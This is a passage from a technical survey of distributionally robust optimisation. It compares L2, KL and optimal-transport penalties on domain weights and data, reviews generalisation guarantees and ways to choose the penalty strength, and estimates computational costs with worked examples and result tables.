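The prompt level alone provides 4.1 of the 4.7 points that TPO gains in the worst group. It also does better than the other two levels on the shifts they target. When the group proportions change, worst-group accuracy is 80.4% with prompt changes only and 76.8% with group weights only. When the preferences change, it is 83.0% with prompt changes only and 80.0% with preference swaps only. The prompt level also raises worst-group accuracy from 77.8% to 83.8% on test data with no shift. It therefore seems to work as a general regulariser, and matching each level to its own shift doesn't explain the gain.

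The transport penalty may contribute little to this. In these experiments, the algorithm takes one ascent step of size 0.001 from the original prompt. The gradient of the squared distance is zero there, so the strength of the penalty can't affect the step. The distance moved depends on the step size, the gradient of the loss and a separate cap on the size of the change. Jian and Yang report that accuracy rises as they relax this cap and then quickly levels off, as one would expect if the single step is too short to reach the higher caps.

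The size of TPO's gain also depends on the model. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four shifts, rose by 4.7 and 3.3 points on two three-billion-parameter models, but by only 0.45 points on a one-billion-parameter model. Each result on the smaller model comes from three runs, so a gain that small could easily be noise.

Jian and Yang tested the preference level separately by swapping the labels of 10% to 40% of the training pairs. When they chose the pairs at random, a method designed for random label errors did best. When they chose the pairs with the clearest preferences, TPO beat all the baselines at the higher corruption rates. This may be because TPO's extra term discourages large margins, so the model fits those wrong labels less confidently.

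### Wasserstein and KL preference optimisation

According to Jian and Yang, *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu et al., 2025) puts one uncertainty set around the whole distribution of preference data, without dividing it into levels. The set is a Wasserstein ball in one version, WDPO, and a KL ball in the other, KLDPO.

The two versions would again differ in both the distance and what the adversary can do, since only the Wasserstein adversary can alter the pairs. They would therefore treat a mislabelled pair differently. If a correct pair has a margin of 3 and a pair with swapped labels has a margin of −3, their losses differ by exactly 3. Under a KL penalty with λ = 1, the mislabelled pair then gets about 20 times the weight of the correct one. An adversary that only moves the prompts leaves the two weights equal.

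Jian and Yang tested only the Wasserstein version, WDPO. On their half-billion-parameter model, its worst-group accuracy over the four shifts was 80.3%, compared with 76.9% for DPO and 81.0% from prompt changes alone, even though WDPO uses no groups. On the one-billion-parameter model, WDPO reached 81.9%, below DPO's 83.2%. These results show that a Wasserstein set can help or hurt, but they do not show whether it is better than a KL set.

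### One penalty for reweighting and moving

Nested adversaries use separate penalties or limits for the weights and the data. Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, combine the two changes in a single distance. To turn the training distribution P into Q, the adversary first reweights the examples to get an intermediate distribution η, and then moves them:

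Dᶜ(Q, P) = min over η of [D(η, P) + OT(η, Q)].

D can be the KL divergence or another measure of reweighting, and the adversary uses the cheapest intermediate distribution. If D is KL, the penalised worst case is

λ log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(Rᵢ/λ)],

where Rᵢ is the robust loss of example i, with μ = λ. Whatever the weights, the adversary does best to move each example to its own worst point, so only the reweighting remains, and the KL best response makes each weight proportional to exp(Rᵢ/λ).

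Changing the domain weights and shifting the data reinforce each other. Suppose the loss is x², the ground cost is squared distance, λ is 2, and the training points are 1 and 2. The robust losses are then 2 and 8, twice the ordinary losses of 1 and 4.

| Adversary | Weight on the second point | Penalised worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Reweights only | 0.82 | 3.02 |
| Moves only | 0.50 | 5.00 |
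| Reweights and moves | 0.95 | 6.71 |

Reweighting alone adds 0.52 to the average loss and shifting the data alone adds 2.5, but together they add 4.21. Shifting the data widens the gap between the two losses, so reweighting then raises the average loss by more.

Scaling the ground cost controls the balance between reweighting and moving. If the scale is very large, only reweighting remains. If it is very small, and λ rises to compensate, the method approaches ordinary OT. If the first step can only reweight whole domains, and each example belongs to one domain, the result is exactly the nested adversary's objective with a KL penalty on the domain weights and every μₖ equal to λ.

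Birrell and Ebrahimi use the method to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. To isolate the effect of reweighting, they keep the transport cost of three existing defences and add reweighting to each. TRADES and MART train on altered images within a fixed distance of the originals, while UDR replaces that limit with a penalty. The table gives accuracy before and after reweighting. AutoAttack, a collection of strong attacks, produced the attacked images. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes instead of 10.

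| Defence | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDR | 48.4% → 48.6% | 81.7% → 80.3% | 41.9% → 43.8% | 73.5% → 70.5% |
| TRADES | 49.1% → 51.8% | 80.8% → 80.8% | 46.7% → 49.9% | 68.1% → 67.1% |
| MART | 48.2% → 50.6% | 81.9% → 81.0% | 44.8% → 50.2% | 68.1% → 65.5% |

Reweighting improved accuracy under attack in all six comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, but usually reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The consistency is encouraging, but the table has no repeat runs. Most of the baseline figures also come from an earlier paper, so differences in implementation could account for part of the gain. The experiment is evidence for combining reweighting with transport, but it doesn't test protection against a change in the mix of domains, because the adversary reweights individual images within each mini-batch.

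## Choosing the penalty strength, and what is guaranteed

A small λ prepares the model for large shifts, but it makes the training loss a less reliable guide to the true loss. When most of the weight is on one hospital, the weighted loss depends mainly on that hospital's scans. For domain weights, a simple formula gives how much precision is lost.

### The cost of uneven weights

Mohri and colleagues bound the gap between the weighted training loss and the true loss on the same mixture of domains. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, domain k has nₖ examples, and there are n examples in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every model and every weight vector p that the adversary may choose,

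true loss ≤ training loss + 2R(p) + ε + √[(1 + χ²) log(N/δ) / (2n)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between p and the sample shares nₖ/n. R(p) measures how flexible the models are, and N is the number of weight vectors in a grid fine enough that every allowed vector is within ε of a grid point.

The χ² term comes from limits on how much a single example can change the weighted loss. Replacing an example in domain k changes it by at most pₖ/nₖ. McDiarmid's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these limits over all examples, Σₖ pₖ²/nₖ = (1 + χ²)/n, to bound how far the loss strays from its average. The *effective sample size*, n/(1 + χ²), therefore replaces n in the bound. If losses vary by the same amount within every domain, this is the number of equally weighted examples that would estimate the loss as precisely.

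If each of the four hospitals has 1,000 scans, equal weights give an effective sample size of 4,000. The L2 adversary at λ = 4 chooses (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75). The squares of these weights sum to 0.625, so the effective sample size is 1,000/0.625 = 1,600. The OT adversary at λ = 0.5 chooses (0, 0.75, 0, 0.25), which also gives 1,600. For a single fixed weight vector and 95% confidence, the last term of the bound is 0.019 with equal weights and 0.031 with either adversary's weights.

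Mohri and colleagues therefore propose subtracting a multiple of χ² from the adversary's objective, which amounts to an L2 penalty when the domains have equal numbers of samples. The penalty steers the adversary away from mixtures whose loss is hard to estimate from the data, so the model gets less protection against those mixtures. It doesn't make the loss estimate for any particular mixture more precise. The penalty's strength remains a hyperparameter, and the bound doesn't determine the penalty's exact form either, since the error grows with the square root of 1 + χ² while the penalty grows with χ².

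### Which penalties protect the sample size

With equal samples, an L2 penalty puts a floor under the effective sample size. The adversary's weights can't be farther from the prior than the best response before projection, whose squared distance is Σₖ (Lₖ − L̄)²/λ². In the hospital example this is 6/λ², so the effective sample size is at least

1,000 / (1/4 + 6/λ²).

To keep the effective sample size above 2,000, λ has to be at least 4.9. During training, one could fix the smallest acceptable effective sample size and solve for λ as the losses change.

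An OT penalty has no such floor because the transport cost doesn't depend on how many examples the receiving domain has. If a small domain is close to the others, a lot of weight can move to it for a small penalty. The table compares the three penalties when one hospital has 100 of the 4,000 scans and the others have 1,300 each. The losses and positions are the same as before, and the prior weights are the sample shares. The chi-squared penalty's strength is set so that it would match L2 at λ = 4 if the samples were equal.

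| Effective sample size | L2, λ = 4 | Chi-squared | OT, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| B has 100 scans | 1,857 | 1,356 | 216 |
| D has 100 scans | 351 | 2,878 | 1,356 |

Even when B is small, the OT adversary moves all of A's and C's weight to B, so 100 scans carry 67.5% of the weight. The transport penalty for this move is only 0.325. The L2 penalty has a similar problem when D is small. The chi-squared penalty avoids the problem in both cases, so it is the version that the bound supports when sample sizes are unequal. Adding a small chi-squared term to an OT penalty could serve the same purpose.

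The floor also depends on using the sample shares as the prior weights. In one experiment, Mohri and colleagues predict income from census records. One domain has 413 people with doctorates, and the other has 32,148 people without them. Equal weights would give an effective sample size of about 1,630, which is 5% of the data. A strong penalty around equal weights would therefore keep the adversary near a mixture whose loss is estimated imprecisely.

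In that experiment the adversary had no penalty. Accuracy on the doctorate domain, the worse of the two, rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. The spread of the doctorate accuracy over 50 runs also rose, from 0.35 to 0.88 points. A larger spread would be expected when training relies more on a few hundred examples, although noise in the adversary's updates could also contribute.

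The choice of domains matters for the same reason. If 4,000 examples come from 400 clients with ten each, an unrestricted adversary can reduce the effective sample size to ten. Mohri and colleagues recommend clustering clients when there are many.

The bound also covers a test distribution that isn't a mixture of the domains if we add the L1 distance (twice the total variation) to the nearest mixture. If a new scanner brightens every image slightly, so that no new image exactly matches an old one, this distance is 2. The bound then exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. A transport distance would be small here, which is why guarantees for new data points usually rely on one.

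### How wide a ball has to be

The obvious way to get a guarantee against a data-level adversary with a hard limit is to make the Wasserstein ball around the training data wide enough to contain the true distribution. The worst-case loss over the ball is then at least the true loss, for every model simultaneously. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn took this approach, and when the data has many dimensions, the radius it requires shrinks very slowly as the number of examples n grows. In d dimensions, the gaps between examples are roughly n^(−1/d) wide, and the probability in those gaps has to move about that far to reach a training example.

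For d above 2, halving the radius of a first-order ball at the same confidence takes about 2^d times as much data. The pixel count overstates d for images, because real images vary in far fewer ways. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) quotes estimates of about 13 dimensions for MNIST and 26 for CIFAR-10. Even at these dimensions, halving the radius would take about 8,000 times as much data for MNIST and 67 million times as much for CIFAR-10.

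With several domains, each one needs its own ball. If six clients' balls each contain the true distribution with probability 95%, the probability that all six do is only 74%. Liu and colleagues show that when clients are similar, one ball can contain every client's true distribution. Suppose no two of these distributions are more than δ apart. If a client's ball would still contain that client's distribution after its radius shrank by δ, the full-size ball contains all the others too. If each client has a 50% chance of providing such a ball, the probability that at least one of the six does is 98%.

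If all the balls contain their targets, the worst-case loss exceeds the true deployment loss by at most L(2r + δ), where L is the loss's sensitivity to the data and r is the largest radius. More data allows a smaller r but leaves δ unchanged, because the adversary may still choose the hardest client when deployment consists mostly of easier ones.

### Guarantees without containing the true distribution

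For a useful guarantee, the ball only has to contain, for each model, some distribution on which the model's loss is at least as high as its true loss. It doesn't have to contain the true distribution. Suppose the loss is a linear function of 100 features, each with variance 1, and there are 10,000 examples. The expected loss depends only on the features' means, and the sample means are off by a distance of about √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Moving every example by that error corrects the means, so a radius of about 0.1 is enough for every choice of coefficients. By comparison, n^(−1/d) is 0.91, and ten times as much data would only lower it to 0.89.

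Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, extend this result beyond linear losses. They prove that when the radius exceeds α/√n, for a constant α, then with high probability the worst-case training loss of every model is at least its true loss. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (2023) had the same rate but required smooth losses and squared Euclidean costs. Le and Malick's result allows ReLU networks and almost any continuous transport cost.

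The proof starts from the dual form of the worst case, the minimum over λ of λρ plus the average penalised loss. When the radius is small enough, the minimising λ can't be close to zero. This keeps the penalised losses well behaved, so their training averages differ from their true averages by an amount of order 1/√n, uniformly over the models. That difference acts like a reduction in the radius:

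worst case on the training data at radius ρ ≥ true worst case at radius ρ − α/√n.

Part of the radius therefore covers sampling error, and the rest protects against a real shift. The radius is measured in transport cost, without taking a root. If the cost is squared distance, a radius of order 1/√n corresponds to a Wasserstein distance of order n^(−1/4).

The assumptions are fairly mild for machine learning. The data must lie in a closed and bounded region, and the set of models must not be too complex, which holds for networks with bounded parameters and a Lipschitz loss. The radius must also stay well below a *critical radius*. Each model has an average transport cost for moving every data point to where that model's loss is highest, and the critical radius is the lowest of these averages over all models. Above the critical radius, at least one model's worst-case loss is its largest possible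 loss. The critical radius must be positive, so no model in the set can have the same loss everywhere.

The theorem's main weakness is its large constants. Even if the largest loss, the complexity measure and the lower limit on λ were all 1, α would be about 293 at 95% confidence, so a radius of 0.1 would need about 8.6 million examples. Le and Malick acknowledge that the constants could be improved, and they leave practical methods for choosing the radius to future work. The theorem is a good reason to stop setting the radius by containment, but it doesn't supply a value to use instead.

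### When the radius stands for a real shift

A radius that shrinks with more data protects against sampling error. If the radius represents a change in the scanners, it should stay the same however much data there is. Birrell and Shen (2026) study a fixed radius in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*. They compare the lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach on the training data with the lowest it could reach on the true distribution, using the same radius for both. For losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the probability that the training-data value exceeds the true-distribution value by 2Dₙ + ε or more is at most exp(−2ε²n), and the same holds in the other direction. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, ε is 0.012. Dₙ depends on the complexity of the models and, in their main examples,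 shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The bound doesn't depend on the radius, so it doesn't get worse for the small fixed radii common in adversarial training. It holds if the loss is bounded and changes at a limited rate as the features change. It also covers transport costs that let examples move freely within a small distance and penalise only longer moves.

Birrell and Shen prove a similar result for adversaries that both reweight and move examples, but only for classification, and rare classes weaken it. The probability that the guarantee fails includes a term for each class. For a class that makes up a fraction π of the n examples, this term is larger than exp(−2nπ²). With 10,000 examples and a class that makes up 1% of them, the term exceeds 13.5%, so the theorem can't provide 95% confidence. This problem disappears with 100,000 examples.

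Neither of these theorems says what happens at one particular deployment site. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the *excess loss* there, the loss above what the best model for that site would have. Their bound for a hard radius r adds up

- L times the distance from the site's distribution to the ball around the true training distribution
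- the amount by which the worst case within r raises the loss of the best model for the training distribution
- a difference between the two environments that doesn't depend on r
- a sampling error of order 1/√n.

Suppose the most sensitive model's loss changes by 2 per unit of distance, the best training model's loss changes by 1, and the deployment distribution is 3 away. The first two terms of the bound are 6 and 0 when r = 0, 0 and 3 when r = 3, and 0 and 6 when r = 6. Their sum is smallest when the radius equals the actual shift, and doubling that radius removes the whole benefit. If the best training model were as sensitive as the most sensitive one, the second term would grow by 2 per unit of radius and cancel the reduction in the first, so the bound would show no advantage for DRO.

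This result means that the choice of radius depends on the conditions at deployment. Li and colleagues observe that the radius cannot be calibrated in a principled way without some information about the shift.

### When a penalty matches a radius

Most of these theorems concern a hard radius, whereas training usually uses a penalty. Liu and colleagues show how the two correspond when the model is fixed. If the penalised adversary moves the data a distance r, the resulting distribution also has the highest loss of any distribution within a ball of radius r around the original data. Every other distribution in that ball has a penalty no larger than this one's, so the penalised adversary would have chosen any that had a higher loss.

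The radius r depends on the model, so it changes during training even when λ is constant. With squared distance as the transport cost and λ = 1, the adversary makes shifts of size 2 when the model's loss has slope 4. If training lowers the slope to 1, the shifts shrink to 0.5. The adversary therefore weakens as the model becomes more robust, as it does under a fixed L2 penalty on domain weights when the losses converge.

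To keep the radius at 2 in this example, λ would have to fall from 1 to 0.25. More generally, for a transport budget ρ, the slope of the dual formula with respect to λ is ρ minus the adversary's average transport cost, so λ should fall when the adversary uses less than its budget and rise when it uses more. λ can fall only so far, though, because Liu and colleagues' convergence proof and Sinha and colleagues' method both require the search for each altered example to have a single peak. For a penalised model, reporting how far the adversary moves examples at the end of training is therefore more informative than reporting λ alone.

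### Setting λ in practice

People usually try several penalty strengths and keep the best. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes K-fold cross-validation as the usual way to choose a radius. This method splits the data into K parts and tests on each part in turn, so it requires solving the robust problem K times for each candidate radius.

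Ordinary validation data contains no shift, so using it to choose λ can leave the adversary too weak for a shift that occurs later. With equal shares of the four hospitals, the original model has a lower validation loss than the model whose loss is 2.2 everywhere, so choosing by validation loss gives an L2 penalty with λ above 15. If hospital D then grows to half of all patients, the original model's loss rises to 2.67, while the other model's stays at 2.2.

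*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes the same bias when the distribution of inputs changes. It also cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who found that model selection can dominate benchmark results, so much that carefully tuned average-loss training matched most specialised methods. A comparison of L2 and OT penalties could easily go wrong in this way if one penalty had a better tuning procedure.

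The evidence that holding out whole domains improves selection is weak. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested a rule that keeps the 16 best configurations on pooled validation data, then picks the one whose average score on held-out domains minus the standard deviation of those scores is highest. Across 14 target domains from two image benchmarks, the rule beat ordinary pooled validation by an average of 0.097 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to 0.960. It did better on five targets and worse on nine. Zaveri cautions that this doesn't show that the two methods are equivalent or that such rules fail in general. With only a few training domains, the held-out ones may not resemble the target.

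Another option is to create the shift artificially. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) orders each group's examples along a line based on their features, then holds out the 20% at one end or the other. It selects the radius with the best minority-group accuracy on the held-out examples. This tests the model on unusual members of known groups, so it suits a data-level penalty better than a penalty on domain weights.

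One can also choose the radius by checking whether its guarantee holds. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) checks how often the average loss on a validation batch stays below the worst-case loss computed in training. This is much weaker than requiring the ambiguity set to contain the true distribution, and it doesn't favor a small radius merely because its average loss is low. But if the validation batches come from the training distribution, the check doesn't test whether the guarantee holds under a shift.

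Another approach, *robust satisficing*, which Li and colleagues compare with DRO, fixes a target loss and looks for the model whose loss rises above it most slowly as the distribution moves away from the training data. This means finding the smallest λ for which some model's penalised worst-case loss is at most the target. Because the target is in units of loss, it also puts different penalties on the same scale. With the hospital model fixed, a target of 2.25 corresponds to λ = 12 for L2 and λ = 0.5 for distance-based OT. In Li and colleagues' analysis, a hard radius does better when the size of the shift is known, while satisficing can do better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated.

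For domain weights, importance-weighted cross-validation is a more direct way to use information about deployment. It corrects for a shift by multiplying each validation example's loss by the ratio of the example's probability at deployment to its probability in training. This ratio is usually hard to estimate, but if only the domain mix changes, it is the domain's deployment share divided by its validation share. Someone who expects D to supply between a quarter and half of the patients can compute the validation loss for several mixtures in that range and choose the λ that does best across them.

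The effective sample size limits this method too. With 100 validation scans per hospital, an estimate for the mixture (0, 0.25, 0, 0.75) is as precise as one from 160 equally weighted scans. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate's standard error is about 0.08. Testing every λ on the same scans removes some of that noise from the comparison, but small differences between settings could still be due to chance.

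## What the penalties cost to compute

How much computation a penalty requires depends mostly on what the adversary changes. Reweighting K domains takes a little arithmetic on K losses, while moving data points takes extra gradient computations for every example. The choice between L2 and OT matters much less, unless there are thousands of domains or the distances between them have to be computed from the data.

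### Updating the domain weights

For an L2 penalty, the main work is the projection that removes negative weights. The domains that keep some weight are those with the largest entries before projection, so after sorting the entries, one only has to decide how many to keep. For each m, the sum of the m largest entries, minus 1 and divided by m, is the constant to subtract from each of them so that the m weights sum to one. The right m is the largest for which the m-th largest entry exceeds its constant.

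For the four hospitals at λ = 3, the sorted entries qₖ + Lₖ/λ are 1.583, 0.917, 0.583 and 0.583. The constants for m = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.583, 0.75 and 0.694. The second entry exceeds its constant but the third doesn't, so only hospitals D and B keep any weight. Sorting takes about K log K operations.

The OT best response compares K destinations for each of K starting domains, which takes about K² operations. The smoothed formula also takes about K² operations, with one exponential per pair, and neither method needs an inner loop.

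An algorithm that updates the weights by gradient steps, like that of Qian and colleagues, needs more computation because it must solve a transport problem between the current weights and the prior at every step. The exact problem is a linear programme with K² unknowns. In *Fast Algorithms for Computational Optimal Transport and Wasserstein Barycenter*, Guo, Ho and Jordan (2020) report that solving it takes about K³ operations in practice. They also cite a method with a theoretical bound of K^2.5, but it was still hard to implement efficiently.

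### How Sinkhorn's algorithm works

With entropic smoothing, each entry of the optimal transport table is exp(−Cᵢⱼ/γ) times one factor for its row and one for its column, where C is the ground cost and γ is the smoothing strength. Guo and colleagues derive this form by setting the derivative of the smoothed problem to zero. Only the 2K factors are unknown, and Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them by alternately rescaling the rows and columns to match their required sums.

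Take the earlier example of two points 3 units apart, with weights changing from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.6), and let γ be 1. The table starts with 1 on the diagonal and exp(−3), about 0.05, elsewhere. Rescaling the rows to sum to 0.7 and 0.3 gives

| | To first point | To second point |
|---|---|---|
| **From first point** | 0.667 | 0.033 |
| **From second point** | 0.014 | 0.286 |

The columns now sum to 0.681 and 0.319 instead of 0.4 and 0.6. Rescaling the columns corrects their sums but changes the row sums, so the algorithm rescales the rows again. After seven such passes, every sum is within 0.001 of its target. The final table has a transport cost of about 0.906, slightly above the unsmoothed minimum of 0.9.

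Each pass goes through the table twice, so it takes about 2K² operations. The number of passes grows as γ shrinks. A very small γ also causes numerical problems, because terms such as exp(−3/0.004) become zero in double-precision arithmetic. Implementations avoid this by working with logarithms.

Guo and colleagues quote a total bound of about K²/ε² for Sinkhorn to approximate the unsmoothed distance to within ε, when costs are at most 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is smaller than K³ only when ε is above 1/√K, which is 0.22 for 20 domains and 0.01 for 10,000. Their own accelerated method has a bound of K^2.5/ε, the geometric mean of the other two, so on this crude comparison it is never the best of the three. However, bounds like these are a poor guide to actual running times.

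### Twenty domains and ten thousand

The table gives rough operation counts, leaving out most constant factors.

| Computation | Operations | K = 20 | K = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 projection | K log K | 90 | 130,000 |
| OT best response, smoothed or not | K² | 400 | 100 million |
| 100 Sinkhorn passes | 200K² | 80,000 | 20 billion |
| Exact OT distance | K³ | 8,000 | 1 trillion |

For comparison, the forward pass of a fully connected network takes about one multiplication per weight for each example, and the backward pass takes about two. With 10 million weights, one gradient step on 256 examples therefore takes about 7.7 billion multiplications.

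With 20 domains, every method in the table takes negligible time, which fits the running times in Qian and colleagues' two-domain test. With 10,000 domains, the OT best response adds about 1% to the time of a gradient step, while 100 Sinkhorn passes take as long as 2.6 gradient steps and an exact solution as long as 130. Since the best response has a closed form, there is little reason to use Sinkhorn or an exact solver. A hard limit on the OT distance doesn't require them either, since one can search over λ and compute the K² best response at each value.

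For a language model with a billion weights, a gradient step on a million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, so even computing the exact solution would add less than 0.1% to that number.

With many domains, the losses take more computation than the penalty. Running the small network on one example from each of 10,000 domains takes 100 billion multiplications, equivalent to 13 gradient steps, and gives only a very noisy estimate of each domain's loss. Both L2 and OT require this computation.

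### The cost of estimating distances

These counts assume that the cost matrix M is already available. Building M from metadata takes almost no computation. Building a symmetric M from OT distances between the domains' data requires computing K(K − 1)/2 distances, which is 190 for 20 domains and about 50 million for 10,000.

Suppose each domain has 1,000 examples with 512 features. For one pair of domains, computing all the distances between examples takes about 510 million multiplications, and 100 Sinkhorn passes take another 200 million. For 20 domains, the whole matrix then takes as much computation as 18 gradient steps of the small network. For 10,000 domains, it takes as much as 4.6 million steps, which would probably exceed the computation needed for training. Fitting a Gaussian with independent features to each domain reduces the 4.6 million steps to about seven, because each pair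 then needs only a comparison of means and standard deviations.

The distances need to be computed only once if the features come from a fixed network. If the features come from the model being trained, the distances go out of date as the model changes, and the practitioner has to choose how often to recompute them.

More computing doesn't remove the sampling error. Two samples from the same distribution almost never match exactly, so the estimated distance between them is positive even though the true distance is zero. For example, suppose each scan at every hospital is equally likely to have the value 0 or 1, and the ground cost is the absolute difference between values. The estimated distance between two hospitals with 10,000 scans each averages about 0.006. Between a hospital with ten scans and a very large one, it averages about 0.12. With many features, the error is usually much larger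 and shrinks more slowly as the data grows.

The error therefore makes small domains look farther away than they are, so the OT adversary tends to move less weight to them. This reduces the risk of moving a lot of weight to a domain with few examples, but it also gives a small hospital less protection merely because it is small. One check is to split a domain's data in half and measure the distance between the halves. If the distance to another domain is no larger than this at similar sample sizes, it is probably noise.

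### Searching for a worst point

Under a data-level OT penalty, most of the computation goes into searching for each example's worst point, because every step of gradient ascent needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. With 20 ascent steps, a training step takes 21 gradient computations per example instead of one. Training for 50 epochs on 50,000 images then takes 52.5 million gradient computations instead of 2.5 million. Any domain-level update with 20 domains takes negligible computation by comparison.

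The condition on λ that guarantees a single peak is rarely practical for a neural network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that for AlexNet, loose upper bounds on how fast the output changes with the input are on the order of a million, and bounding the curvature is usually harder. A λ large enough for the guarantee would keep the examples so close to their original positions that training would be nearly the same as without an adversary. In practice, people use a smaller λ and accept whatever peak the search finds.

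### Exact solutions for simple models

For many linear models, the search is unnecessary because the worst case reduces to a norm on the parameters. An exact solution also exists for the wider class of losses that are the maximum of J functions, each convex in the model's parameters and concave in the data. Absolute error, for example, is the maximum of y − βᵀx and βᵀx − y.

Because each piece is concave, the adversary needs only one destination per piece. If it spreads an example's probability over several points on the same piece, replacing them with their average doesn't lower the piece's expected value, and it doesn't raise the transport cost if that cost is convex. So each example has at most J destinations, and a change of variables turns the problem into a convex programme that standard solvers can handle. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derived this programme for the case where the transport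 cost is plain distance.

The programme is exact but large. With N examples in d dimensions and J pieces, it has a displacement vector for each example and piece, or NJd numbers in total. In *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) tested two commercial solvers on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory. With 500 examples, 500 dimensions and three pieces, MOSEK ran out of memory and Gurobi exceeded the ten-minute limit. Neural networks don't generally have this structure.

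Their alternative avoids building the large programme. It treats the transport radius as a budget to divide among the examples:

1. Set a price λ for transport.
2. For each example separately, find the budget that gives the largest loss net of that price. At most two pieces matter for any one example, so the algorithm tries every pair of pieces. It relies on an *oracle*, a subroutine that finds the worst point for one piece within a given distance.
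3. Raise the price if the examples together use more than the radius allows, and lower it if they use less.

The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of examples and quadratically with the number of pieces. The multiplier on the hard limit is the same λ as in the penalised problem, so replacing the limit with a penalty would remove the third step. Training alternates between finding the worst distribution and taking a gradient step to reduce the model's loss under it.

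On synthetic problems with a fixed model, the results matched MOSEK's to a relative error of about 10⁻⁵. Running times were comparable with only ten examples, and the method kept working at sizes where both solvers failed. Training was slower, with fifty iterations on 100 examples in 100 dimensions taking 160 seconds. The method therefore extends exact solutions to medium-sized problems but doesn't compete with gradient ascent on large datasets.

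Better software can also reduce computing time. In *DRO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present dro, a Python library that covers 14 kinds of DRO. It solves linear and kernel models almost exactly and uses approximate methods for neural networks and tree ensembles. They speed up the solver by handling constraints in batches and approximating some large problems. The table gives average running times in seconds before and after these changes.

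| Method | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| KL, reweights examples | 1.84 → 0.18 | 32.2 → 2.3 |
| Total variation, reweights examples | 4.03 → 0.08 | 44.7 → 0.9 |
| Moment optimal transport, a hybrid distance | 13.1 → 0.8 | 351 → 11.4 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | 114 → 11.8 | 9,977 → 141 |

After the speed-up, the two transport methods still take 5 to 150 times as long as the two reweighting methods at 10,000 examples. Liu and colleagues report no time for plain Wasserstein DRO, which should be much faster for linear models when it reduces to a norm.

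### Sampling instead of searching

*Sinkhorn DRO*, which Wang, Gao and Xie developed, applies entropic smoothing to the data-level problem. As with the smoothed domain weights, the solution is a softmax, here over possible data points. With squared distance as the ground cost, and up to a constant, the penalised worst case for example i is

λγ log E[exp(ℓ(z)/(λγ))],

where z is the example plus Gaussian noise with variance γ/2 in each direction. The algorithm can therefore draw noisy copies of the example and give more weight to those with a high loss, without looking for a peak.

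Because the logarithm is outside the average, estimates from a few copies tend to be too low. Suppose λγ is 1 and a noisy copy has a loss of 0 or 4 with equal probability. The true value is 3.33, but estimates from one copy average 2 and estimates from two copies average 2.66. Sinkhorn DRO reduces this bias with a method that randomly varies the number of copies.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found this estimator too noisy for images, perhaps because random noise in thousands of pixels rarely points in a harmful direction. They replaced it with 20 gradient-guided sampling steps on eight copies of each image, or about 160 gradient computations per image. This version of the smoothed adversary therefore required more computation than the search it was meant to replace.

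### Sharing the search between examples

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' own methods try to get a stronger adversary from the computing that the search already uses. They do this partly by avoiding the wasted transport described earlier, which can be large. In one of their two-dimensional examples, gradient ascent moves (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6, but swapping the destinations lowers the total to 28.0. With λ = 3, the swap raises the adversary's objective by about 13 per example. (The earlier illustration of this waste put the two examples on a line for simplicity, but there gradient ascent with small enough steps can't make them cross.)

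In general, the adversary's objective falls short of its maximum by at least λ times the average waste. They propose two remedies.

*Multi-start particle ascent* pauses the search every few steps and lets each example switch to the best point that any example in the batch has found. This takes about B² comparisons for a batch of B, or 65,536 for 256 images, which is little compute compared with the gradients. *Multi-start particle ascent* proves that the result approaches the true worst case for any λ as the batch grows, but the proof requires enough starting points to cover the space, and no realistic batch of images has that many.

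The other method trains a second network that moves every example. When transport is measured by squared distance, an optimal map is the gradient of a convex function. In one dimension, this means the map never reverses the order of two points. The method uses a network whose output is convex in its input and takes the gradient of that output as the map, so no other map can produce the same distribution with less transport.

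Both penalties were tested on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The network trained normally for 200 epochs and then against each adversary for 50. Training used four A100 GPUs.

| Adversary | Time (seconds) | Unaltered | AutoAttack | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.1% | 0.2% | 81.9% |
| Fixed distance per image | 659 | 90.1% | 50.3% | 79.9% |
| Penalised gradient ascent | 1,320 | 90.1% | 48.9% | 79.2% |
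| Sinkhorn DRO | 6,241 | 90.0% | 49.6% | 79.4% |
| Multi-start ascent | 3,612 | 91.4% | 54.5% | 83.2% |
| Convex-network map | 4,037 | 91.4% | 57.7% | 82.8% |

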